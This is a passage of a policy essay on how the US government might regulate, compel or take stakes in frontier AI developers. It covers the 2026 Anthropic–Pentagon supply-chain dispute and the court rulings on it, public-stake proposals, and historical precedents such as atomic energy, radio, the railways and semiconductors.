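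Taking only a copy of the weights might be cheaper. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government would probably owe something for the copy. If the government kept the weights secure and used them only for defence, the company could keep selling the same model and its loss might be modest. If the weights leaked, the company could lose most of its value.

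The government usually owes owners no compensation when it regulates them. Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have weighed how much a rule costs the owner, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of rule it is, and owners usually lose. The government could therefore delay a model's release for safety testing without buying the developer. This gives a Congress that wants to limit spending a strong reason to prefer regulation to ownership.

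### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In 2026 the government threatened to use one of these powers against Anthropic and then used another. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company had a top-secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick targets and fire without a human decision.

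In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon argued that the law already limited what the armed forces could do and that a supplier should not add further limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

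An incident that month added to the distrust. According to press reports, Anthropic had asked the defence software company Palantir about Claude's role in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, later wrote that the inquiry made him doubt whether the software would keep working in a crisis. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

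Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

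Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not cooperate during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and banned every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

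Michael afterwards wrote a four-page risk assessment, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March under both the 2010 and 2018 laws. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed. The Pentagon told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

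Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under the 2018 law. The other lawsuit went to Judge Lin in San Francisco and challenged the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. She suspended all three on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of judges managing military procurement during an armed conflict.

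### The two rulings

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had acted without first giving it a hearing. The 2010 law concerns a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that the label did not fit because Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain why milder measures would not work. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported his ban on all business with Anthropic.

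Lin rejected one important argument from Anthropic, which had cited *Youngstown* to claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. She held that a few passing references to procurement statutes were not enough to prove this. She objected to Trump's order because of retaliation and the lack of a hearing, so the ruling leaves largely open how far a president can direct federal purchasing when neither is at issue.

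Less than a month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the wider wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. He reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that those refusals had already blocked requests from government users. In his view, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

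Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor that honestly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
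|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 law on sensitive military systems | 2018 law on information technology |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one designation | The other designation |
| Main reason the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Later notice was enough |
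| Outcome | Government lost | Government won |

### How two courts could disagree

Much of the difference comes from the statutes, since an open refusal can be "manipulation" by "any person" under one without being subversion by "an adversary" under the other. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. The government had urged the court to keep the cases apart, and MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued the two designations were distinct actions.

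Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed about why the government had acted, and the statutes do not explain that disagreement. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial motive, so she required the government to prove that it would have done the same to a company that had refused quietly. She thought it had failed to do so, because Anthropic had imposed similar limits for two years without anyone raising a security concern. The D.C. Circuit thought the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract clause, and found no link to the company's views on regulation.

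Lin was also reviewing more of the government's conduct than the Washington judges were. The government action before her included Trump's statement calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and the post in which Hegseth announced his ban and accused the company of "arrogance". The Washington judges were reviewing a procurement decision, and asked mainly whether the Pentagon had enough support for its assessment of the risk. Lin, like them, accepted that she owed the Pentagon deference on security, but thought its finding had too little support to uphold even with the greatest deference.

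The judges also drew different conclusions about the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit was more worried about new versions, because Anthropic decides how to train them and the armed forces cannot keep using an old model for ever.

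That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On the majority's reading, a defence secretary could probably find a supply-chain risk at OpenAI or Google too. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for important parts of its reading, even though Congress's discussions pointed to a different kind of threat.

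Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be sure what they can rely on. This is a good reason to change suppliers, but a weaker reason to call the old one a security risk, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract without that label and Amodei had offered to help with the handover.

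### What has happened since

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests. The petition was still pending in November.

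The exclusion under the 2018 law still stands. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. Hegseth lost his ban on doing business with the company, but cautious contractors may carry out part of it voluntarily. Other parts of the government have continued to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

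### Refusing a supplier and compelling one

Both courts agreed that the military does not have to buy AI on terms it dislikes. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and her order did not require it to use Claude. The dispute was over what the government could do beyond cancelling a contract. For now, at least under the 2018 law, it can also bar its contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work, though the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change that.

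No court has decided whether the government can force a developer to supply a model. Hegseth threatened to use the DPA but never did, so Anthropic had no order to challenge. The government's other direct intervention that year, the temporary restriction on Fable 5, did not raise this question because it stopped a company from providing a model.

If a president issued such an order, the outcome would probably depend on what it demanded. The government would have its best chance if it demanded a model the company already sells, and it could point out that the act covers services as well as goods. Removing a contractual limit would be harder because of the rule on regular terms of sale. The government could reply that a private company's terms cannot override a law meant for national defence, and a judge who shared the D.C. Circuit majority's concerns might agree.

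An order to retrain the model would be the most legally doubtful. Apart from whether a retrained model would count as a new product, the developer could argue that choosing how a model responds is expression, and that the First Amendment protects it from having to express the government's choices. Courts have accepted similar arguments about how social media companies select posts, but have not settled whether that protection covers training an AI model. The government would answer that a tool for selecting targets is a product and that nobody treats its output as the company's opinion.

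The Pentagon may not need to win that case, because a company can give in before going to court. Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from other customers, though it still estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might drop its limits as soon as an official mentioned the label.

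## Can the state own part of the industry without running it?

Buying a leading AI developer outright would cost the US government hundreds of billions of dollars. It could instead take a smaller stake and leave the managers in place. Its powers over the company would then depend on the kind of shares it held.

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on profits. The claim produces cash only if the directors pay a dividend or the owner sells. Shareholders use their votes to elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, and to approve a few large decisions such as a merger. Even a large shareholder has no right to tell engineers what to build or to take a copy of the model weights. A shareholder's voting power can also differ from the size of their stake. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of its shares, because most of his shares carry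 ten votes each.

A *golden share* is usually a single share that pays little or nothing but lets its holder veto certain decisions. When Britain privatised the engine maker Rolls-Royce and what is now BAE Systems in the 1980s, it kept a golden share in each, mainly to prevent foreign control. China gets similar influence from very small holdings. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

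### What Washington got from Intel, MP Materials and US Steel

The Trump administration has announced about 30 deals for shares in companies, 17 of them through the Commerce Department, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Three of the best-known deals have very different terms.

| Company | What the government received | What it gave | What it can decide |
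|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel, June 2025 | One golden share | Approval of the company's sale to Nippon Steel | Vetoes over some plant closures, moving jobs abroad and cuts to promised investment; one director |
| MP Materials, July 2025 | Preferred shares and warrants, about 15% of the company if converted | $400 million | Little through the shares; separate contracts secure supply |
| Intel, August 2025 | 9.9% of the shares | $8.9 billion in grants already awarded but not yet paid | Very little, since it agreed to vote with the board on most matters |

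The government bought its Intel shares at $20.47 each. By May 2026 they were worth more than $50 billion, Malay Mail (2026) reported, although other chip companies' shares had risen too. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder, but the government gave up some of the power it had held when it was only funding the company through grants. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) explains that the deal removed the profit-sharing terms from an earlier $2.2 billion grant, along with the clawback terms, which let the government demand its money back if Intel broke its promises.

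MP Materials mines rare earths in California and makes the magnets that go into fighter jets and missiles. The Pentagon wanted a supply that did not depend on China, and secured it mainly by contract. It guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and promised to buy all the magnets from a new factory for ten years. The Pentagon also bought shares in the company, which let taxpayers profit if the plan works, but the armed forces would get their magnets even if the state owned no shares.

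The US Steel share pays no dividend, but it has probably changed US Steel's behaviour more directly than the Intel holding has changed Intel's. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned that the president would use his veto. Trump had justified the share on national security grounds, but its first reported use protected jobs at one plant.

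### From 5% to 50%: the proposals for AI

By early December 2026, no AI developer had publicly agreed to give the government shares. The largest proposal was the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate on 18 June. It would tax companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue, payable in newly issued shares, until the government held half of every class. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more. Because the tax would apply to each class separately, founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

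Companies such as Google would first have to split off their AI businesses within 90 days. A seven-member commission would then vote the public's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. Those representatives would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

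Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would be worth only about $0.9 trillion at their latest valuations, so most of that estimate must come from other businesses, including chipmakers and cloud companies. The payments assume that the fund distributes 5% of its value each year:

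$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030 each

The fund would have difficulty finding cash for its payments. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, and AI companies spend most of what they earn on growth. In Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute said he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

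OpenAI's own proposal is a tenth of that size. On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes the idea as a fund that every leading American developer would contribute to, modelled on Alaska's, which gives residents a yearly share of the state's oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage and a deal might need an act of Congress. No other leading developer had signalled that it would join, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

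OpenAI had a reason to please officials. Six days earlier, it had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Some investors quoted in Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) said the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) argues that Trump was pressing the companies, demanding a cut in return for leaving them alone. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested a government stake in early 2025, long before the dispute over GPT-5.6.

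Trump has been enthusiastic but vague. On 5 June he said that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His claim that he was discussing the idea with the big AI companies surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner. On 10 June he said the public would become "very rich". His advisers disagreed about the method. Semafor reports that Lutnick wanted a national wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. The Treasury has since arranged to accept donated shares for these accounts, but only shares in publicly traded companies.

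In an interview published on 1 October, Trump told *TIME* that he would not nationalise the frontier developers. Asked about taking shares in them as he had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### Sharing wealth, rescuing a company, controlling a capability

These proposals mix up three purposes that call for different kinds of ownership. To share wealth, the public needs a claim on profits. To rescue a failing company, somebody has to put in money. To control a military capability, the government needs the power to make decisions, or a contract that settles them in advance.

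A 5% non-voting public stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If a fund held the stake and paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year, or about $63 if OpenAI grew to ten times its present value. This would share a small amount of wealth, as long as the fund could raise the cash for the payments.

Suppose the Pentagon asks OpenAI to remove a restriction from a model on its classified networks, and OpenAI refuses. Each American would still get the $6, but the Pentagon couldn't use the government's shares to get the restriction removed, because they carry no vote and no right to the weights or the service. Adding votes would hardly help, since the other shareholders would have 95% of them.

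A golden share would give the government more control, but only over decisions that require its consent. The government could use one to stop OpenAI from selling itself to a foreign buyer or moving its weights abroad, but a veto could not make engineers train a model they did not want to train. That would take a contract, a statute or control of the board. The government can also sometimes block a company's actions without owning shares. It owned none in Anthropic when it forced Fable 5 off the market, or in OpenAI when it held back GPT-5.6.

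A rescue brings the company money, unlike a gift of shares or a tax paid in shares. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, it put in about $50 billion and took 61% of the reorganised company. It had sold all its shares by the end of 2013, at a loss of about $11 billion. Sanders's bill forbids his fund from supporting a failing company.

Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies that lose so much money "a bailout in a blazer". OpenAI reportedly projected in internal documents that its losses would total $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. That description would fit if the government bought new shares from OpenAI, but not if it received them free. Even a free stake could lead to a bailout later, because a government that had promised voters a yearly payment from OpenAI would find it harder to let the company collapse.

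### National laboratories from failed companies

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the government take over AI companies only after investors had given up on them. In an August 2026 essay, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may be valuable to the public without ever being good investments. A frontier model is expensive to train and out of date within months, rivals sell similar products, and Chinese developers give comparable models away. If the companies failed for these reasons, Schneier and Sanders would turn them into government agencies.

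The plan would divide each company in two. Researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity company, locally or regionally owned and with strict rules on prices. The laboratories would train only on properly licensed data, take no advertising money and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence. This is full nationalisation, but the plan does not call for the armed forces to run the laboratories.

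The economic argument applies Ding and Dafoe's infrastructure logic to companies that investors have abandoned. The state would also pay far less if it waited for a company to fail, because shareholders in a bankrupt company are paid last and often get nothing.

But the state would still have to buy or rent data centres for its computing utility, because OpenAI and Anthropic own so few of their computers. Pay is also a problem. Schneier and Sanders want civil-service salaries and would let anyone who objects leave. That is easier to accept if the private laboratories have all failed than if Google is still hiring. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. These laboratories show that a state can build useful models, but none competes with the leading American ones.

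One or both companies may never collapse. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's sales in May were running at nearly $47 billion a year and that it was heading for its first profitable quarter. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. If OpenAI alone failed, another company might well buy its models and hire its staff, and the government would have to explain why a public laboratory would serve people better than that buyer.

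### Would a part-owner regulate gently?

A government that owns shares in an AI developer makes money when the developer grows and loses money when a regulator delays a product. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If a safety review cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose $4.3 billion and a 50% stake $43 billion. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, worries that officials would put investment returns ahead of protecting the public.

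The American Action Forum adds that a government that owns part of a company has reason to favour it over rivals. Companies with government directors could lobby from inside for rules that keep newcomers out, or see federal contracts early. Their suppliers might compete for the White House's approval instead of offering the best product.

There is some evidence that governments enforce rules less strictly against organisations they own. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental rules more often and were less likely to face penalties. But these were wholly public bodies, many of them run by local governments that cannot easily close a water system, so a 5% state holding in a technology company might weaken enforcement much less.

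The government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. That is a bigger claim on profits than a 5% stake, and few people think it stops officials from regulating. Unlike a stake in OpenAI, the tax applies to OpenAI's rivals too, so it gives the Treasury no reason to prefer one of them. A fund that held the same percentage of every leading developer, as Altman suggested, would be nearly as neutral, but it would still give the government a reason to protect those developers against start-ups and free Chinese models.

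Non-voting shares would stop officials from using the state's holding to interfere in the company, but officials would still be tempted to regulate gently because the holding's value would depend on the share price. The government would also give up whatever control it wanted from the holding.

An independent fund could help by separating the people who manage the shares from those who decide on releases. Norway's oil fund also invests only abroad, so it never owns shares in the companies that Norway regulates. An American AI fund could not do the same, because its purpose would be to own shares in American AI companies. If every household received payments from the fund, a safety rule that reduced them would also be hard to defend to voters, however independent the fund's managers were. Alaska's governor roughly halved the state's oil dividend in 2016, and his successor won election two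 years later on a promise to restore it.

To protect its commission, Sanders's bill would limit each party to four of the seven seats, ban members from owning AI shares and require every vote to be published. The president could remove members only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court has cut back such protections since 2020 and might strike this one down. No such rules apply to the president's investments. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government bought its shares. The White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

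Unlike a passive fund, Sanders's commission could push for safety at a company's expense, which answers the worry about gentle regulation. But it would own half of every major competitor. The American Action Forum points out that antitrust law normally bars one person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. The bill bans coordinating competitors, but the Forum doubts this would work when every representative has the same goals. The ban could also obstruct the commission's safety work. If the commission told OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models so that neither felt forced to rush, it would arguably be coordinating competitors.

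## What happened when states took over militarily important technologies, and when they did not?

Governments have made different choices about whether to take over technologies their armed forces needed. The United States built atomic energy as a state monopoly. It ran the railways for two years and then handed them back, and it failed to keep radio for the Navy. It left computer chips to private firms, although at first it was their only customer. More recently, Britain bought two small military suppliers outright. Differences in how much the armed forces needed each technology, how many civilians wanted it and who knew how to make it work help explain the outcomes.

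### Atomic energy, 1942–54

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942. The government paid for and owned the plants, but private companies ran most of them. DuPont, for example, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. University physicists and industrial engineers supplied the expertise, and Army officers under General Leslie Groves organised and guarded the work.

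When the war ended, Congress had to decide who would run the atomic program in peacetime. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that the Army helped to draft the first proposal, the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have created a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit. A history by the U.S. Department of Energy says that many scientists at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, and at other sites opposed the bill because they wanted to exchange research freely again. President Truman withdrew his support, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that gave control to civilians. Both bills put a commission in charge and differed over how large a role officers could have in it, though people often remember the dispute as one between civilian and military control.

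Groves thought McMahon's bill was weak on security and objected to civilians holding the bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the Senate nevertheless approved the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and that Truman signed it on 1 August.

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a five-member Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of every plant able to make enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission also owned the material, whoever had made it, and had to compensate anyone who lost property as a result. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon, or build one without the commission's permission. Anyone who passed on secret data with intent to injure the United States could face execution. Private companies could mine uranium ore but needed a licence to sell it.

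The armed forces kept a formal say in the commission's work. An officer had to head its weapons division, and a committee from the War and Navy departments could take objections to their secretaries, who could refer them to the president for a final decision. Most of the commission's early budget went to weapons and the material for them, so civilian control changed who gave the orders more than what the laboratories produced.

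The act barred the United States from sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. In practice, it ended the wartime partnership with Britain. The government's monopoly at home did not stop other countries from developing the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain tested its own in 1952.

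In 1946 Congress declared that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* explains that President Eisenhower wanted American industry to develop nuclear power, and in 1954 a new law let private firms own reactors under the licensing system that still governs them. The government kept ownership of the reactor fuel until 1964 and did not sell its uranium-enrichment business until 1998. Nuclear weapons have always remained in public ownership, although presidents moved most of the stockpile from the Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces during the 1950s.

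### Radio, 1917–20

Radio already had private owners and paying customers when the US Navy tried to take it over. It was used mainly to send messages to ships and across oceans, and by 1912 the only important American operator was a subsidiary of the British company Marconi. The Navy needed radio to direct its fleet and disliked depending on a foreign firm. In December 1916, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. He complained of interference between stations and argued that the government must own them before any sign of war.

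The United States entered the First World War before Congress had reached a decision. The next day, 7 April 1917, the Navy took control of the country's radio stations, using powers that a 1912 law gave the president. It operated 53 of them and shut nearly all the others, according to the magazine Reason.

Daniels then tried to make the arrangement permanent by buying the stations. The New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918) reported that purchases from Marconi and another company had raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111, and that the Navy now owned all but 16 of the commercial shore stations. Congress had not agreed to the purchases. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, describes a hearing that December where a congressman accused Daniels of taking over the commercial systems without the committee's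 knowledge. Marconi led the opposition. Radio engineers had already argued that government competition would discourage invention, and the Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses. On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill.

The Navy's officers changed their aim from owning radio to keeping it American. General Electric made the Alexanderson alternator, then the best machine for sending radio signals across an ocean. British Marconi had offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters. In April 1919 Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's directors in New York and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard told the company that President Wilson was interested in the matter, though accounts disagree about when. The directors gave up the sale, which left the company with a device that had cost over $1 million to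 develop and had no obvious buyer.

General Electric solved that problem by buying out the British shareholders of Marconi's American subsidiary and founding the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919. Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963) reports that every director had to be an American citizen, foreigners could vote no more than 20% of the shares, and the company invited a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings. Bullard took that role. Little changed for the American Marconi staff who moved to RCA except their employer's name.

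The Navy therefore got American control without passing a law or owning a share. It did have some leverage, since the British directors sold partly because they believed Congress might legislate against foreign owners. Howeth, a retired naval captain, flatters the officers in his account, but he also records how quickly their influence faded. Daniels had hesitated to endorse a private monopoly, so RCA went ahead without a government charter. Within two and a half years its chairman, Owen Young, said he knew of no department that could speak with authority on radio. RCA came to dominate the industry so thoroughly that the Justice Department sued it in 1930, and two years later General Electric agreed to give up its holding in RCA.

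Broadcasting, the most important civilian market for radio, appeared only after the stations went back to private owners on 1 March 1920. Barnouw's *Tower in Babel* counts one licensed station with a regular broadcasting service that year and more than 500 new ones in 1922. Daniels's proposals had dealt with messages to ships and across oceans. A naval monopoly might have prevented broadcasting from growing, but nobody can be sure. Britain gave its broadcasting to a public corporation, the BBC, in 1927 and soon had millions of listeners.

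### The railways, 1917–20

The railways were a giant private industry long before the state stepped in. In late 1917 trains full of war supplies jammed the eastern ports, while factories elsewhere ran short of freight cars. The law required the companies to compete, so they could not simply pool their cars and tracks. The network could fail even if each company ran its own line sensibly, which is the infrastructure problem that Ding and Dafoe describe.

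President Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December 1917 under an army funding law of 1916 that let him take over transport in wartime, whereas Truman had no such statute for the steel mills in 1952. Burns stresses in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the government rented the railways and never took title to them. Congress settled the terms in the Federal Control Act of March 1918, which paid each company its average operating income for the three years to June 1917.

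The new Railroad Administration ran some 360,000 miles of track with more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo headed it, but experienced railwaymen still ran the trains. His successor, Walker Hines, came from the Santa Fe railway. The administration suspended the rules against pooling and cut unnecessary passenger services. According to History's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*, it ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 locomotives to standard designs for $380 million. Wages and other costs rose faster than the railways' income, and taxpayers covered the difference.

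Railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. But the 1918 law required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty, and neither Wilson nor most of the public wanted to keep them. Congress set new terms in the *Transportation Act of 1920*, and the companies got their railways back on 1 March 1920, the same day as the radio stations. The government guaranteed their profits for six months and agreed to pay more than $530 million. Freight rates then rose sharply, which angered farmers, according to EBSCO's *On the Transportation Act of 1920*.

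Martorelli (2024), in the magazine *Financial History*, judges the experiment "reasonably successful" but controversial, and notes that the country did not repeat it in the next world war. That is right except for a three-week seizure over a pay dispute in the winter of 1943–44. For most of the Second World War, a federal office coordinated traffic while the companies ran their own trains.

### Computer chips, 1958–78

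An integrated circuit combines many transistors on one piece of silicon. The American armed forces wanted these chips because they made guidance computers small and light enough to fit in a missile. Jack Kilby built the first one at Texas Instruments in 1958, mostly without military money (Mowery, 2011, *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*). Much like a prize, the prospect of large military orders persuaded the company to spend its own money on something that would meet military requirements.

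The state had an earlier chance to take control of the transistor, which Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented in 1947. Bell Labs managers worried that the armed forces would classify the device, and showed it privately to military researchers in June 1948, partly to find out. The researchers did not demand that it be classified. Three years later the armed forces paid for 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a conference on transistors, so that more companies could learn to use transistors.

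Then the government became the chip industry's first customer. The guidance computer for the Apollo Moon missions used 200,000 chips at $20–30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, and by 1965 the Minuteman II missile used even more. The table combines annual figures from History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* with Mowery's for 1978.

| Year | All chips shipped by US firms | Bought by the government | Government share |
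|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | about $208 million | 10% |

The estimates differ for some years (Mowery gives 55% for 1965), but the direction is clear. Government purchases grew about fiftyfold while the government's share fell to a tenth, because civilian sales grew much faster. The early government orders helped civilian sales grow. The cost of making these devices fell by 20–30% each time total output doubled, so military purchases soon made chips affordable for computer makers and factories. Robert Noyce of Fairchild, the other inventor of the chip, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of government money had also led to about $100 million of research and development spending. Noyce was not a neutral source,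 because he ran a division that sold chips to the military.

The Pentagon had to worry about relying on a single private chip supplier, as it does with AI, so it used *second sourcing*, which required a company that won an order to help a competitor make an identical chip by handing over designs and some manufacturing knowledge. This protected the armed forces if a supplier failed or left the business, and it spread skills through the industry. Antitrust law had a similar effect when AT&T settled a federal lawsuit in 1956 by agreeing to license its transistor patents to anyone at nominal rates.

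The drawback was clear by the 1970s, when chips made to military specifications often lagged behind commercial ones. In 1980 the Pentagon began a programme to close the gap, budgeted at a little over $200 million for six years. It lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Mowery attributes the failure to the government's small share of a market that civilian buyers by then dominated. That share has since shrunk further, and Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors* puts the Pentagon at about 1% of world demand. The armed forces got far better and cheaper chips than a state factory would probably have made, but they lost most of their influence over what the industry made next.

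### A forge and a factory, 2021–24

Britain bought two firms that the market was failing to keep in business. One was Sheffield Forgemasters, which makes very large steel castings and forgings, including parts for nuclear submarines. In July 2021 the Ministry of Defence offered £2.56 million for all its shares and took on its debts. The ministry's statement, *UK Government to acquire Sheffield Forgemasters International Limited*, describes the company as the only available manufacturer able to make such parts to the required standard. The ministry also promised up to £400 million for new equipment over ten years and aimed to return the business to the private sector eventually.

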